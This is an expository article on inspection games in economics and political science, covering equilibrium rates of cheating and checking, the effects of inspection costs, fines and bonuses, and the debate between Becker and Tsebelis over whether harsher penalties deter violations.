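# Inspection games: equilibria and contracts when monitoring is costly

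## What is an inspection game?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties in which one can check, at a cost, whether the other has followed a rule. The second party would gain by breaking the rule if nobody checked. Economists, political scientists and arms-control analysts use the model to work out how much cheating and checking to expect when each side anticipates the other, and how contracts, fines or announcements change those amounts.

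The usual first example is an employer and a worker. The worker can do the job or shirk. Doing the job takes effort and earns the employer revenue. The employer owes a flat wage and may withhold it only with proof of shirking, which only an inspection can supply. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, took this case from a textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole and put numbers on it for a laboratory experiment. A finished job was worth 40 points to the employer, the wage was 20, the worker's effort cost 15 and an inspection cost 15. The experimenters then added a constant to each player's earnings to keep them all positive, which gave four possible outcomes:

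| | Worker works | Worker shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer inspects** | employer 30, worker 20 | employer 10, worker 15 |
| **Employer does not inspect** | employer 45, worker 20 | employer 5, worker 35 |

Neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. Their combined payoff is highest, at 65 points, when the worker works and the employer does not inspect. It falls to 50 if the worker works and the employer inspects, 40 if the worker shirks without being inspected, and 25 if an inspection catches the worker shirking.

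The *inspector* can check the conduct of the *inspectee*. Where a contract links them, economists call them the principal and the agent, and call the underlying problem *moral hazard*, meaning that the agent's effort is hidden from the principal, who bears its consequences. Hidden effort is not always unknown, since an employer who sees no revenue may be sure that the worker shirked and need the inspection only for evidence that a court would accept. A ticket inspector on a train, by contrast, does not know whether a passenger has a ticket before asking. The game has the same form in both cases because the penalty depends on an inspection that costs money.

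### Why no fixed pair of actions is stable

Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The simplest strategy is a fixed action, or pure strategy, such as always shirking or never inspecting. To find out whether the employer's game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, we only need to check, for each of the four cells, whether either player would gain by switching actions alone.

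The best cell for the pair is the one where the worker works and the employer does not inspect. The worker earns 20 points there but could earn 35 by shirking, so the worker shirks. This leaves the employer with 5 points. Inspecting would raise that to 10 by saving the wage, so the employer inspects. The worker now has 15 points and no wage, but would have 20 points by working, so the worker goes back to work. The employer is then spending 15 points to confirm that nothing is wrong, so it stops inspecting, which raises its payoff from 30 points to 45 and returns the pair to the first cell. In every cell, one of the players can gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

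Nothing here hangs on the particular numbers. Four letters carry the general case. The inspectee gains *g* from an undetected violation and pays a penalty *p* when an inspection uncovers one. An inspection costs the inspector *k*, and catching a violation is worth *r*. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the game in this notation, which it takes from the sociologist Heiko Rauhut:

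| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | inspector −*k*, inspectee 0 | inspector *r* − *k*, inspectee *g* − *p* |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | inspector 0, inspectee 0 | inspector 0, inspectee *g* |

An inspector who misses a violation gets zero, even though an undetected violation usually hurts, because the inspector's payoffs count only what the inspection changes. In the first table, undetected shirking cuts the employer's payoff from 45 points to 5, but the employer loses the revenue from an unfinished job with or without an inspection, so the loss doesn't affect whether to inspect. The letter *r* is the difference that the inspection makes to the inspector before the cost of the check, such as a fine collected, a wage saved or damage averted. In the employer's game, *g* is the 15 points of effort that a shirker saves, *p* is the wage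 of 20 that the shirker forfeits, *k* is 15 and *r* is the 20 points of wage that the employer keeps. None of the letters includes the 40 points of revenue, although they are the reason why shirking is a loss to the pair.

Each step in the cycle of best responses around the payoff table depends on one inequality, and if any one of the four fails, the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium.

- The worker leaves the best cell because *g* is greater than zero. Without a temptation to shirk, the worker would simply work and the employer would never check.
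- The employer starts inspecting because *r* is greater than *k*. If catching a shirker were worth less than the inspection cost, the employer would put up with shirking.
- The worker returns to work because *p* is greater than *g*. With a penalty smaller than the gain, the worker would shirk in full view of the inspector.
- The employer stops inspecting because *k* is greater than zero. If inspections were free, the employer could inspect every time, the worker would work every time, and neither would have a reason to change.

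The last inequality is what makes inspection games distinctive. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a model of treaty verification that leaves out the cost of inspecting and any chance of a false alarm. In equilibrium, the state complies if inspections are likely enough to catch a violation and the punishment is heavy enough relative to the gain from violating. When he adds false alarms, which harm both sides, steady compliance is no longer an equilibrium. The risk of a false accusation can therefore have the same effect as a cost of inspecting.

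The same four letters fit settings that look quite different:

| Setting | *g* | *p* | *k* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and worker | effort saved | wage withheld | cost of the check | wage saved |
| Ticket inspector and passenger | fare saved | fine | cost of checking one passenger | fine collected |
| Tax office and taxpayer | tax saved by under-reporting | that tax plus penalties | cost of an audit | tax and penalties recovered |

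Avenhaus based the passenger version on a complaint reported in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in July 1997. Munich's city treasurer had objected that ticket inspectors on the region's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus first considers two extremes. A single inspector for the whole network would find fare dodgers everywhere and collect many fines, which would answer the treasurer's objection but ruin ticket revenue. With enough inspectors to check every passenger, everyone would pay, and the inspectors would cost a great deal and collect no fines. Neither extreme can last because, as with the employer and the worker, one side would always want to change its choice in response to the other's.

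If no fixed action is stable, the players have to be unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* is a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities, such as inspecting each day with probability 0.3. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The inspection game has exactly one, in which the inspectee sometimes violates and the inspector sometimes checks. It is described by the *violation rate* *x* and the *inspection rate* *y*, each of which can be a probability or a share of a population. With one worker and one employer, *x* is the probability that the worker shirks today. With a city full of passengers, *x* is the share who travel without a ticket, and no individual needs to randomize. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, use the population reading.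 People in their model copy whatever seems to be working for others, and the violation rate is a crime rate that changes over time.

### An opponent is different from a risk

The chance of inspection differs from the chance of rain because it depends on an inspector who is thinking about how people will behave. Tsebelis (1989) made this comparison in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Somebody without an umbrella who wonders whether to stay at home faces a decision under uncertainty, since their choice has no effect on the rain. A driver in a hurry who wonders whether the police are out is playing a game against police who are thinking about drivers. Tsebelis called treating the driver's problem like the umbrella problem the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

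Suppose the worker takes the risk of inspection as fixed at one half. Shirking then brings 15 points half the time and 35 the other half, an average of 25, which beats the 20 from working. If the risk is four in five, the average falls to 19 and working is better. An analysis using only decision theory would end there, because it takes the risk as given. But if the worker always works, the employer is paying for inspections that never find anything. An employer who noticed this would inspect less, and the risk would no longer be four in five. A game-theoretic analysis therefore has to explain the inspection rate as well as the violation rate.

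Economists' standard models of tax compliance predicted how much income a rational taxpayer would declare, given some probability of an audit and some penalty. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, objected that these models left out the tax agency, which reads the returns and then decides whom to audit. Their own model made the US Internal Revenue Service a player that aims to collect as much as possible, net of the cost of audits. They acknowledged that this aim is debatable, but any model that includes the agency as a player has to assume some aim. They also allowed for people who declare their income correctly regardless of the chance of being caught, so only some of the taxpayers in their model are strategic.

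The inspector's opponent also distinguishes an inspection game from related models. A factory that samples its output for defects has no opponent. In a search game, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, there is an opponent, but one who is entitled to evade the searcher. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, reserve the term "inspection game" for cases in which the inspector wants to keep the other side from breaking a rule or an agreement.

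*Commitment* is the inspector's ability to set an inspection policy in advance and be believed, so that the inspectee faces a fixed risk of inspection. The literature also calls it inspector leadership, or the Stackelberg version of the game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. If the employer could bind herself to inspect four times in five, the worker would work, and the temptation to save on inspections would no longer matter. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, thought the assumption natural for an inspector but not for the inspectee. An inspector can openly announce the probability of an inspection, but an inspectee that has already promised to comply can hardly announce the probability that it will break its promise.

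Announcing an inspection policy is easier than getting people to believe it. Graetz and his co-authors considered a tax agency that publishes its audit policy before the returns come in. Once the agency has the returns, it will usually do better by departing from the policy. Taxpayers expect this, so the announcement has no effect on what they declare. Graetz and his co-authors therefore ruled out such "empty threats" and had their agency decide on audits only after reading the returns. Whether a given inspector can commit to a policy depends on institutions (laws, budgets, a reputation to lose) and can't be settled by the mathematics.

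### Where the model came from

The first inspection games came out of the Cold War. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of treaty inspections. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on arms production, or tremors that could be underground nuclear tests. Ordinary statistical sampling assumes that nobody has arranged the population to mislead the sampler, but Dresher started from the possibility that somebody had. Avenhaus and Krieger think this was probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature.

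Dresher's game was zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Maschler dropped that restriction four years later, and von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, also credits him with introducing inspector leadership. Dropping the restriction matters for arms control, where a discovered violation may be a disaster for both sides, with the violator facing sanctions and the inspector left with a broken treaty. An inspector with those preferences wants above all to deter violations, and a zero-sum game cannot represent an outcome that both players want to avoid.

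Later research followed the arms control treaties. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, date the work on a nuclear test ban to 1961 to 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then led researchers to study material accountancy, the comparison of declared with measured stocks of nuclear material. This required them to consider measurement error, since a small discrepancy may be due to theft or to an imprecise scale. From 1985 they had to deal with agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and with the failures of verification in Iraq and North Korea.

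Economists came to inspection games by a different route, through the study of law enforcement. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated it as a problem of public spending: the state chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the chance of conviction, and it chooses the size and form of the punishment. Offenders in this tradition weigh gains against risks. Work on tax evasion adopted Becker's model of the offender in the following decade, and Graetz and his co-authors set out to correct that literature in 1986. Kolokoltsov and his co-authors credit Tsebelis with the first use of inspection games in criminal justice.

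Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection games* (2002), written for the *Handbook of Game Theory*. By then it covered arms control, auditing and accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. They described inspection as statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspectee can manipulate the data, and gave leadership a central place. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applied the basic game to overseeing AI systems, with a "solver" as the inspectee and an "auditor" as the inspector.

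## How often do people cheat and inspectors check, and what does the cost of inspection change?

In the inspection game's only equilibrium, both players randomize. Each player must therefore expect the same payoff from each of their actions, since a player who expected more from one would always choose it. This condition determines how often the inspectee violates and how often the inspector checks.

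In a new example, the employer pays the worker a wage of 20 points, which the worker forfeits if an inspection finds shirking. Doing the job costs the worker 8 points of effort and earns the employer 60. An inspection costs the employer 5.

| | Worker works | Worker shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer inspects** | employer 35, worker 12 | employer −5, worker 0 |
| **Employer does not inspect** | employer 40, worker 12 | employer −20, worker 20 |

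In the general game's notation, the gain from shirking *g* is 8 and the inspection cost *k* is 5. The penalty *p* and the inspector's gain from catching a shirker *r* are both 20, because the employer keeps the wage that the shirker forfeits.

### Deriving the two rates

Suppose the inspectee violates with probability *x*. An inspection then brings the inspector *r* with probability *x* and always costs *k*. On average, inspecting is better than not inspecting by *xr* − *k*, which is 20*x* − 5 in the example.

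If that difference were positive, the inspector would check every time. The inspectee would then comply every time, so *x* would be zero and the difference would be negative after all. If the difference were negative, the inspector would never check and the inspectee would always violate. With *x* equal to 1 the difference would be *r* − *k*, which is positive. Both assumptions contradict themselves, so the difference must be zero:

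*x* = *k*/*r* = 5/20 = 25%

The inspectee's side works in the same way. If the inspector checks with probability *y*, a violation brings *g* for certain and costs *p* with probability *y*, so violating is better than complying by *g* − *yp*. A positive difference would lead the inspectee to violate every time and the inspector to check every time, which would make the difference *g* − *p*, a negative number. A negative difference would lead the inspectee to comply and the inspector to stop checking, which would make it *g*, a positive one. Again, only zero is left:

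*y* = *g*/*p* = 8/20 = 40%

So the worker shirks a quarter of the time and the employer inspects two-fifths of the time. Bowles and Chen (2025) obtain the same result for an employment game of this kind in *Allocation, Distribution, and Policy*, a book of solved economics problems. In their game, *p* and *r* both equal the wage, so the shirking rate is the inspection cost divided by the wage, and the inspection rate is the effort cost divided by the wage.

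In equilibrium, each player's two actions give the same average payoff. An employer who never inspects receives 60 points three-quarters of the time and always pays the 20-point wage, for an average of 45 − 20 = 25 points. Always inspecting also averages 25. The worker gets 12 points by working. Shirking also averages 12, because it brings 20 points the 60% of the time that the employer doesn't inspect and nothing otherwise.

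Over a hundred typical days, the worker works on 75, 30 of them under inspection, and shirks on 25, 10 of which the employer catches. Together they earn an average of 37 points a day, compared with the 52 they would earn if the worker always worked and the employer never inspected. Inspections account for only 2 of the 15 lost points, and undone work accounts for the other 13. The worker earns 12 points a day in either case, so the whole loss falls on the employer, whose payoff drops from 40 to 25.

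### Inspections that only break even

The condition *xr* = *k* means that, in equilibrium, inspections save the employer exactly what they cost. In the hundred days above, the employer spends 200 points on 40 inspections, catches shirking 10 times and saves 200 points in wages.

Avenhaus expressed the same condition in money for the Munich ticket inspectors. The operator collects the fine, so the share of passengers without a ticket is the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, and the share of passengers checked is the fare divided by the fine. Suppose the fare is 3 euros, the fine 60 and the cost of a check 1.50. One passenger in forty would then travel without a ticket, inspectors would check one in twenty, and the fines would just cover the cost of the checks. A habitual fare dodger would save 3 euros a trip but pay the 60-euro fine on average one trip in twenty, and so would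 spend as much as an honest passenger.

Munich's inspectors fell well short of that, although Avenhaus reports that the city's actual rate of checks roughly fitted the formula. He suggests two reasons for the shortfall. Habitual dodgers learn to recognize the inspectors and escape before the check, and the inspectors did not allow enough for differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travel. If he is right about the first reason, dodgers make up a smaller share of the passengers inspectors reach than of all passengers on the trains, and the city treasurer's accounts understated fare dodging.

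In the employer's game, inspections only break even, but the risk of being inspected keeps three-quarters of the work getting done. Without that risk, the worker would always shirk. When the employer decides whether to inspect today, the worker has already chosen whether to work, so an inspection can only save the wage if the worker shirked. An employer who could credibly promise to inspect slightly more than 40% of the time would earn almost 38 points instead of 25, because the worker would respond to the promise by working.

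### What a rate of 25% describes

The rate of cheating can describe how often one worker cheats or, as with the Munich passengers, what share of a population does. *An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004) treats the two interpretations as equivalent. An employer who meets a random worker faces the same risk whether a quarter of workers always shirk or each worker shirks a quarter of the time.

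On either reading, neither player has a positive reason to keep to the equilibrium. If the employer inspects 40% of the time, the worker earns 12 points whether they work always, never or only on some days. Bowles and Chen describe such an equilibrium as not *strict*, meaning that a player who deviates alone doesn't end up worse off. This leaves open why the shirking rate should be 25% rather than 10% or 60%.

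Other rates would not last. If 10% of workers shirked, an inspection would save 2 points on average and cost 5, so employers would stop inspecting and more workers would shirk. If 60% shirked, an inspection would save 12 points, so employers would inspect everyone and workers would return to work. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, *k*/*r* is the lowest violation rate at which inspecting is worthwhile, and *g*/*p* is the lowest inspection rate at which complying is worthwhile. In the paper's model of very large populations whose members copy more successful peers, the two rates circle around these thresholds without settling on them. Their averages over a full cycle are *k*/*r* and *g*/*p*.

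In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi gave another explanation for random-looking behaviour. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player can see. Suppose the effort of doing the job is spread evenly between 7.5 and 8.5 points across workers, and the cost of an inspection is spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5 points across employers. In equilibrium, workers whose effort exceeds about 8.25 shirk and the rest work, while employers whose inspection cost is below about 4.91 inspect and the rest do not. Nobody randomizes, and almost everyone has a definite reason for their choice, but behaviour looks random to outsiders because they can't see these differences in payoffs. In this example, 24.6% of workers shirk and 41.3% of employers inspect, and the rates approach the original 25% and 40% as the variation shrinks.

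### Why each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs

The violation rate *k*/*r* depends only on the inspector's payoffs, and the inspection rate *g*/*p* depends only on the inspectee's. So in equilibrium, a worker who finds the job harder does not shirk more, contrary to what one might expect.

Suppose the effort cost rises from 8 points to 12. At the old inspection rate of 40%, shirking still yields 12 points but working now yields only 8, so workers begin to shirk more. Employers then gain more from inspecting than it costs them, so they inspect more. The process can settle only at an inspection rate of 12/20, or 60%, where workers are again indifferent between working and shirking. Shirking must also return to 25%, because at any higher rate employers would keep adding inspections. The higher effort cost therefore raises the inspection rate and lowers the worker's payoff from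 12 to 8, but leaves the shirking rate and the employer's payoff unchanged.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare the players to a penalty taker and a goalkeeper. The goalkeeper wants to dive the way the ball goes, and the kicker wants to shoot the other way. A kicker who always favoured one corner would be easy to stop, so what the kicker should do depends on what the goalkeeper stands to gain. The comparison is limited because a kicker may well try to be unpredictable, whereas a worker need not know or care about the employer's costs. The worker only has to respond to the risk of inspection, and the employer to the amount of shirking.

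Neither formula includes the 60 points of output. If the job were worth 120 points to the employer, the worker would still shirk 25% of the time and the employer would still inspect 40% of the time, although the employer would lose twice as much from each lapse. If an inspection came early enough to save half of the 60 points, *r* would rise from 20 to 50 and shirking would fall to 10%.

The model of crime by Kolokoltsov and colleagues takes this second form. The criminal's profit is also the inspector's loss, and an inspector who catches the criminal averts that loss and collects a fine. If inspections always detect crime, the violation rate is the cost of inspection divided by the sum of the profit and the fine. More profitable crimes are therefore rarer in equilibrium, because the inspector has more to gain from stopping them. This result assumes that inspectors count the victim's full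 loss as their own. A police force that does not would have a smaller *r* and face more crime.

### What a costlier inspection changes

If the cost of an inspection doubles from 5 points to 10, perhaps because the work has moved to a distant site, employers stop inspecting, because an inspection saves only 5 points on average while 25% of workers shirk. Workers find that nobody checks and shirk more. Once half of them shirk, an inspection saves 10 points on average, which again covers its cost. The inspection rate has to return to 40%, still the only rate at which workers are indifferent between working and shirking.

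The costlier inspection therefore leads to more shirking and leaves the number of inspections unchanged:

| Cost of an inspection | Shirking | Inspection | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 40% | 32.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 10 | 12 |
| 15 | 75% | 40% | −5 | 12 |
| 25 | 100% | 0% | −20 | 20 |

When inspections become more expensive, the employer loses much more than the extra spending on them. Nosenzo and colleagues give a general formula for this game, in which the employer earns the output minus the wage, minus the inspection cost multiplied by the ratio of output to wage. Here that ratio is 60/20, so each extra point of inspection cost lowers the employer's payoff by 3 points. The employer inspects only 40% of the time, so 0.4 of those points go to inspections, and the other 2.6 are lost to additional shirking. Halving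 the cost from 5 points to 2.5 raises the employer's payoff by 7.5 points a day, of which one point is saved on inspections.

When inspections are more expensive, more workers shirk, but they don't earn more as long as the employer still inspects. Each worker faces the same 40% chance of inspection and earns the same 12 points on average.

Comparing two such workplaces could easily give a false impression of what inspections do. The employer whose inspections cost 10 points each spends 4 points a day on them, and the employer whose inspections cost 5 points each spends 2, yet shirking is twice as common at the first workplace. Inspections do not cause the extra shirking, because the higher cost per inspection raises both spending and shirking.

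### When the formulas stop applying

Both ratios are probabilities, so neither can exceed one. Each reaches one exactly where the cycle of best responses breaks.

If *k* is greater than *r*, nobody inspects and everybody violates. In the employer's game, this happens when an inspection costs more than the 20-point wage it could save. As the cost rises toward 20, the shirking rate climbs steadily to 100%, while the inspection rate stays at 40%. Above 20, inspections stop and workers' earnings jump from 12 points to 20. At exactly 20, an inspection that catches a shirker only breaks even, so the employer has no reason to start inspecting.

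The employer would stop hiring long before that. At an inspection cost of 13⅓ points, two workers in three shirk, and the average output of 20 points just covers the wage. At any higher cost, the employer does better not to hire, even though an inspection that catches a shirker would still be worth making. The job then goes undone, although it would bring the employer and worker 52 points between them.

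If *p* is less than *g*, everybody violates, and the inspector checks every time as long as *r* is greater than *k*, because every check finds a violation. For example, if a transport operator set its fine below the fare, all its passengers would travel without tickets and pay the fine to an inspector instead. If *p* equals *g*, a violator who is certain to be caught breaks even, so the penalty still gives no reason to prefer complying.

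If both inequalities fail, everybody violates and nobody checks. Bowles and Chen's best-response rules cover all of these cases. The worker shirks whenever the inspection rate is below *g*/*p*, and the employer inspects whenever the shirking rate is above *k*/*r*. The worker therefore always shirks when *g*/*p* is greater than one, and the employer never inspects when *k*/*r* is greater than one. Kolokoltsov and his co-authors impose the same two inequalities in a model where an inspection can miss a violation, with the expected penalty and the expected gain from a catch in place of *p* and *r*.

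### Fines and bonuses

An employer who is unhappy with 25% shirking might fine shirkers as well as withhold their wage, or pay a bonus to workers whom an inspection finds working. Suppose the fine or bonus is 5 points and the inspection cost is again 5.

Both schemes have the same effect on the worker's incentive to work. Each raises the difference an inspection makes between working and shirking from 20 points to 25, so the inspection rate at which the worker is indifferent falls from 8/20 (40%) to 8/25 (32%). It doesn't matter who receives the fine or pays the bonus, because the worker's payoffs are the same either way.

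For the employer, it matters a great deal.

- If the employer keeps the fine, catching a shirker is worth 25 points instead of 20. A lower shirking rate is enough to make inspections worthwhile, and *x* falls to 5/25, or 20%.
- If the state takes the fine, catching a shirker is still worth 20 points to the employer, and *x* stays at 25%. The only effect is that the employer inspects less often.
- If the employer pays the bonus, inspecting an honest worker becomes more expensive. It used to cost 5 points and now costs 10, while catching a shirker still brings in 20 − 5 = 15. The employer is indifferent when the average gain from catching shirkers equals the average cost of the inspections and bonuses.

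With a bonus of *b*, the last condition is *xr* = *k* + (1 − *x*)*b*, because the employer pays the bonus only when the inspected worker is not shirking. Collecting the terms in *x* gives

*x* = (*k* + *b*)/(*r* + *b*) = (5 + 5)/(20 + 5) = 40%

The bonus raises shirking from 25% to 40%. Because *r* is greater than *k*, shirking increases with *b*, and a bonus of 15 points would bring it to 57%. If the employer still inspected 40% of the time, the bonus would make everyone want to work. But the employer now loses money on every inspection that finds an honest worker, and inspects so much less often that workers go back to shirking.

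If the state paid the bonus, inspecting an honest worker would cost the employer no more than before, and shirking would remain at 25%. The payoffs differ as well:

| Scheme | Shirking | Inspection | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine or bonus | 25% | 40% | 25 | 12 |
| Shirker pays 5 to the employer | 20% | 32% | 28 | 12 |
| Shirker pays 5 to the state | 25% | 32% | 25 | 12 |
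| Employer pays 5 to the inspected worker | 40% | 32% | 16 | 13.6 |
| State pays 5 to the inspected worker | 25% | 32% | 25 | 13.6 |

A fine leaves the worker's average payoff unchanged, since the worker can always earn 12 points by working and never pay the fine. The 5-point bonus raises the worker's average payoff by 1.6 points because inspections happen on 32% of days. When the employer pays the bonus, the employer loses 9 points while the worker gains 1.6, and most of the difference is lost output.

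*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard prediction that fines on violators deter violations and bonuses for compliers encourage violations. In the algebra, fines change the violation rate only if the inspector receives them, and bonuses change it only if the inspector pays them. In the paper's experiment, fines did deter violations.

A higher wage combines features of a fine and a bonus. A wage of 25 points raises both what a shirker stands to lose and what the employer can save, so *p* and *r* both rise to 25. Shirking falls to 20% and inspection to 32%, just as with the fine that the employer keeps. But the employer earns only 23 points, because the extra 5 go to every worker who isn't caught shirking, and the worker's payoff rises to 17. Bowles and Chen's formula for the equilibrium divides the effort cost by the wage, so it gives less monitoring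 at a higher wage. Their comment that higher wages lead to more monitoring instead describes the employer's first reaction, since each catch now saves more money.

The result for the state's fine also depends on every inspection costing the same. Suppose instead that each additional inspection costs more than the one before, for example because the employer has to pay overtime. Shirking then depends on the cost of the last inspection, which is lower with the fine because fewer inspections are needed. If that cost is 5 points at an inspection rate of 40% and falls in proportion to the rate, it is 4 points at 32%. Shirking would then fall to 4/20, or 20%, even though the state takes the whole fine.

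Who collects the penalty differs between applications. A transport operator may keep its fines, and a tax office recovers unpaid tax, so a larger penalty raises *r* along with *p*. A prison sentence brings the police no income. Rauhut and Junker model this case by giving the inspector the same reward for each detected crime, whatever the punishment. They set the gain from a theft at 5 points, the inspection cost at 5 and the inspector's reward at 10. When they raise the punishment from 6 points to 25, the equilibrium inspection rate drops from 83% to 20%, but the predicted theft rate stays at 50%.

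## Do harsher penalties reduce violations?

In Rauhut and Junker's game, the theft rate does not respond to punishment. This contradicts the economic theory of crime that Becker founded in 1968, and presumably also the beliefs of legislators who raise fines. The results differ because Becker assumes that the chance of being caught stays the same when the penalty changes, whereas in an inspection game that chance depends on inspectors, who respond to the change.

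### Becker's case for high fines and few checks

Suppose a person would gain *g* from a violation, and inspectors would check that person with probability *y* and then impose a penalty *p*. The average penalty is *yp*, so a person who doesn't mind risk violates if *g* is greater than *yp*. If *g* ranges evenly from 0 to 16 points across the population, inspectors check 40% of people and the penalty is 20 points, then the average penalty is 8 points and half the population violates. Raising the penalty to 25 points raises the average to 10, and 37.5% of the population violates. At 40 points the average is 16, which equals the largest gain, so nobody violates.

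Offenders respond only to the product *yp*, but inspections cost the public much more than fines, because an inspection takes an inspector's time while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. A government could therefore halve inspections to 20%, double the fine to 40 points and keep violations at 50% for half the inspection cost, then do the same again. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, sums up Becker's advice as the highest possible penalty with the lowest possible chance of being caught.

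This advice has problems even if the chance of being caught is fixed. If stealing a lamb already carries the maximum penalty, a thief faces no extra penalty for stealing a sheep instead. Severe penalties also do more damage when officials get a case wrong. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, mention corrupt tax officials and harsh punishment for honest mistakes, and conclude that harsher penalties call for more cautious prosecution.

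### Tsebelis's reply

Tsebelis objected to the assumption that the chance of being caught is fixed. A harsher penalty deters violations at first, but inspectors who find fewer violations have less reason to inspect, so inspections then fall.

Suppose each inspection costs the inspector 5 points and each catch is worth 20. In equilibrium, 25% of people must violate, because inspections would stop at any lower rate. If gains from violating are spread evenly from 0 to 16 points, the violators are those who would gain more than 12, so the expected penalty must be 12 points. That requires inspecting 60% of people when the penalty is 20 points but only 48% when it is 25, and the same people violate either way. If inspectors had kept checking 60% of people, the harsher penalty would have cut violations to about 6%.

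The violation rate is still *k*/*r* when inspectees differ, so a harsher penalty still does not reduce violations, contrary to Becker's prediction. The outcome does resemble his advice, because the harsher penalty keeps violations at the same level with fewer checks. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. In the example, making a catch worth 25 points instead of 20 would cut violations to 20%.

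Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, called the result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition". They worried that it undercut economic policy analysis, which assumes that people respond to incentives, but they showed that it fails if the policymaker can move first and stick to a policy. If both sides move at once, it holds only when the players choose among separate options and the change in payoffs is small.

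### Small and large changes in the fine

Franckx worked out how large a change has to be. In his model, the legislature sets a standard, such as a pollution limit, and the fines for violating it. A firm chooses how much to spend on meeting the standard, and an agency decides how often to inspect. The agency's staff benefit from catching a violator, perhaps through a better career, but they don't receive the fines.

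Suppose full compliance costs the firm 12 points, half measures cost 6 and doing nothing costs 0. An inspection costs the agency 5 points. Catching a firm that took half measures is worth 10 to the agency, and catching one that did nothing is worth 20. Four sets of fines then give these equilibria:

| Fine for half measures | Fine for doing nothing | What firms do | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
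| 4 | 20 | all take half measures | 100% |
| 8 | 40 | 50% comply, 50% take half measures | 75% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% comply, 50% take half measures | 60% |
| 30 | 50 | 75% comply, 25% do nothing | 24% |

With the lowest fines, a firm that expects an inspection loses 10 points by taking half measures (6 for the measures and 4 for the fine), which is less than it would lose by complying. So it takes half measures even though it expects to be caught, and the agency always inspects because each catch is worth more than the inspection costs. Doubling both fines raises the firm's loss to 14 points, which is more than it would lose by complying, so this is no longer an equilibrium. In the new equilibrium, half the firms comply, because a one-in-two chance of a catch worth 10 points to the agency just covers the cost of an inspection.

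The next increase, of a quarter, changes nothing except the inspection rate. In the last row, the legislature triples only the fine for half measures. Firms then stop taking half measures, and those that still violate do nothing to control pollution. Catching one of these firms is worth 20 points to the agency, so it keeps inspecting even when just 25% of firms violate. There are half as many violators as before, but each saves twice as much on pollution control.

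Franckx concluded that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen were right about large changes in penalties, which can alter the kind of violation firms commit, and that Tsebelis was right about small changes, which alter only inspections. However, when firms use mixed strategies in equilibrium, no fine brings full compliance.

### Inspectors whose costs differ

In Tsebelis's game, every inspector stops inspecting when violations fall below the same rate. Real inspectors have different costs, because some have a long drive to the site or more urgent work. Suppose the cost of an inspection, *k*, ranges evenly from 0 to 10 points across inspectors, a catch is worth 20 points to each of them, and *g* again ranges evenly from 0 to 16.

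An inspector checks if the average gain from doing so, 20*x*, is greater than that inspector's cost. Since costs range evenly up to 10, the share of inspectors who check is

*y* = 20*x*/10 = 2*x*

A person violates if *g* is greater than *yp*, so the share of violators is

*x* = 1 − *yp*/16

Putting 2*x* in place of *y* and solving gives

*x* = 8/(8 + *p*) and *y* = 16/(8 + *p*)

The penalty now appears in the violation rate. Raising it from 20 to 25 points cuts violations from 28.6% to 24.2% and inspections from 57.1% to 48.5%. The table compares this with what would happen if inspectors did not react at all, as Becker assumed, and if they all had the same cost, as Tsebelis assumed:

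| | Violations | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Penalty of 25, inspectors do not react | 10.7% | 57.1% |
| Penalty of 25, every inspection costs 5.7 | 28.6% | 45.7% |
| Penalty of 25, inspection costs range from 0 to 10 | 24.2% | 48.5% |

Inspectors cut back when violations fall, and this cancels about three-quarters of the deterrence that Becker's theory would predict. The rest survives because only the inspectors with the highest costs stop inspecting. If costs ranged only from 4.5 to 5.5 points, the same increase in the penalty would cut violations only from 25.5% to 24.9%. The paradox is therefore a limiting case that nearly holds when inspectors have very similar costs.

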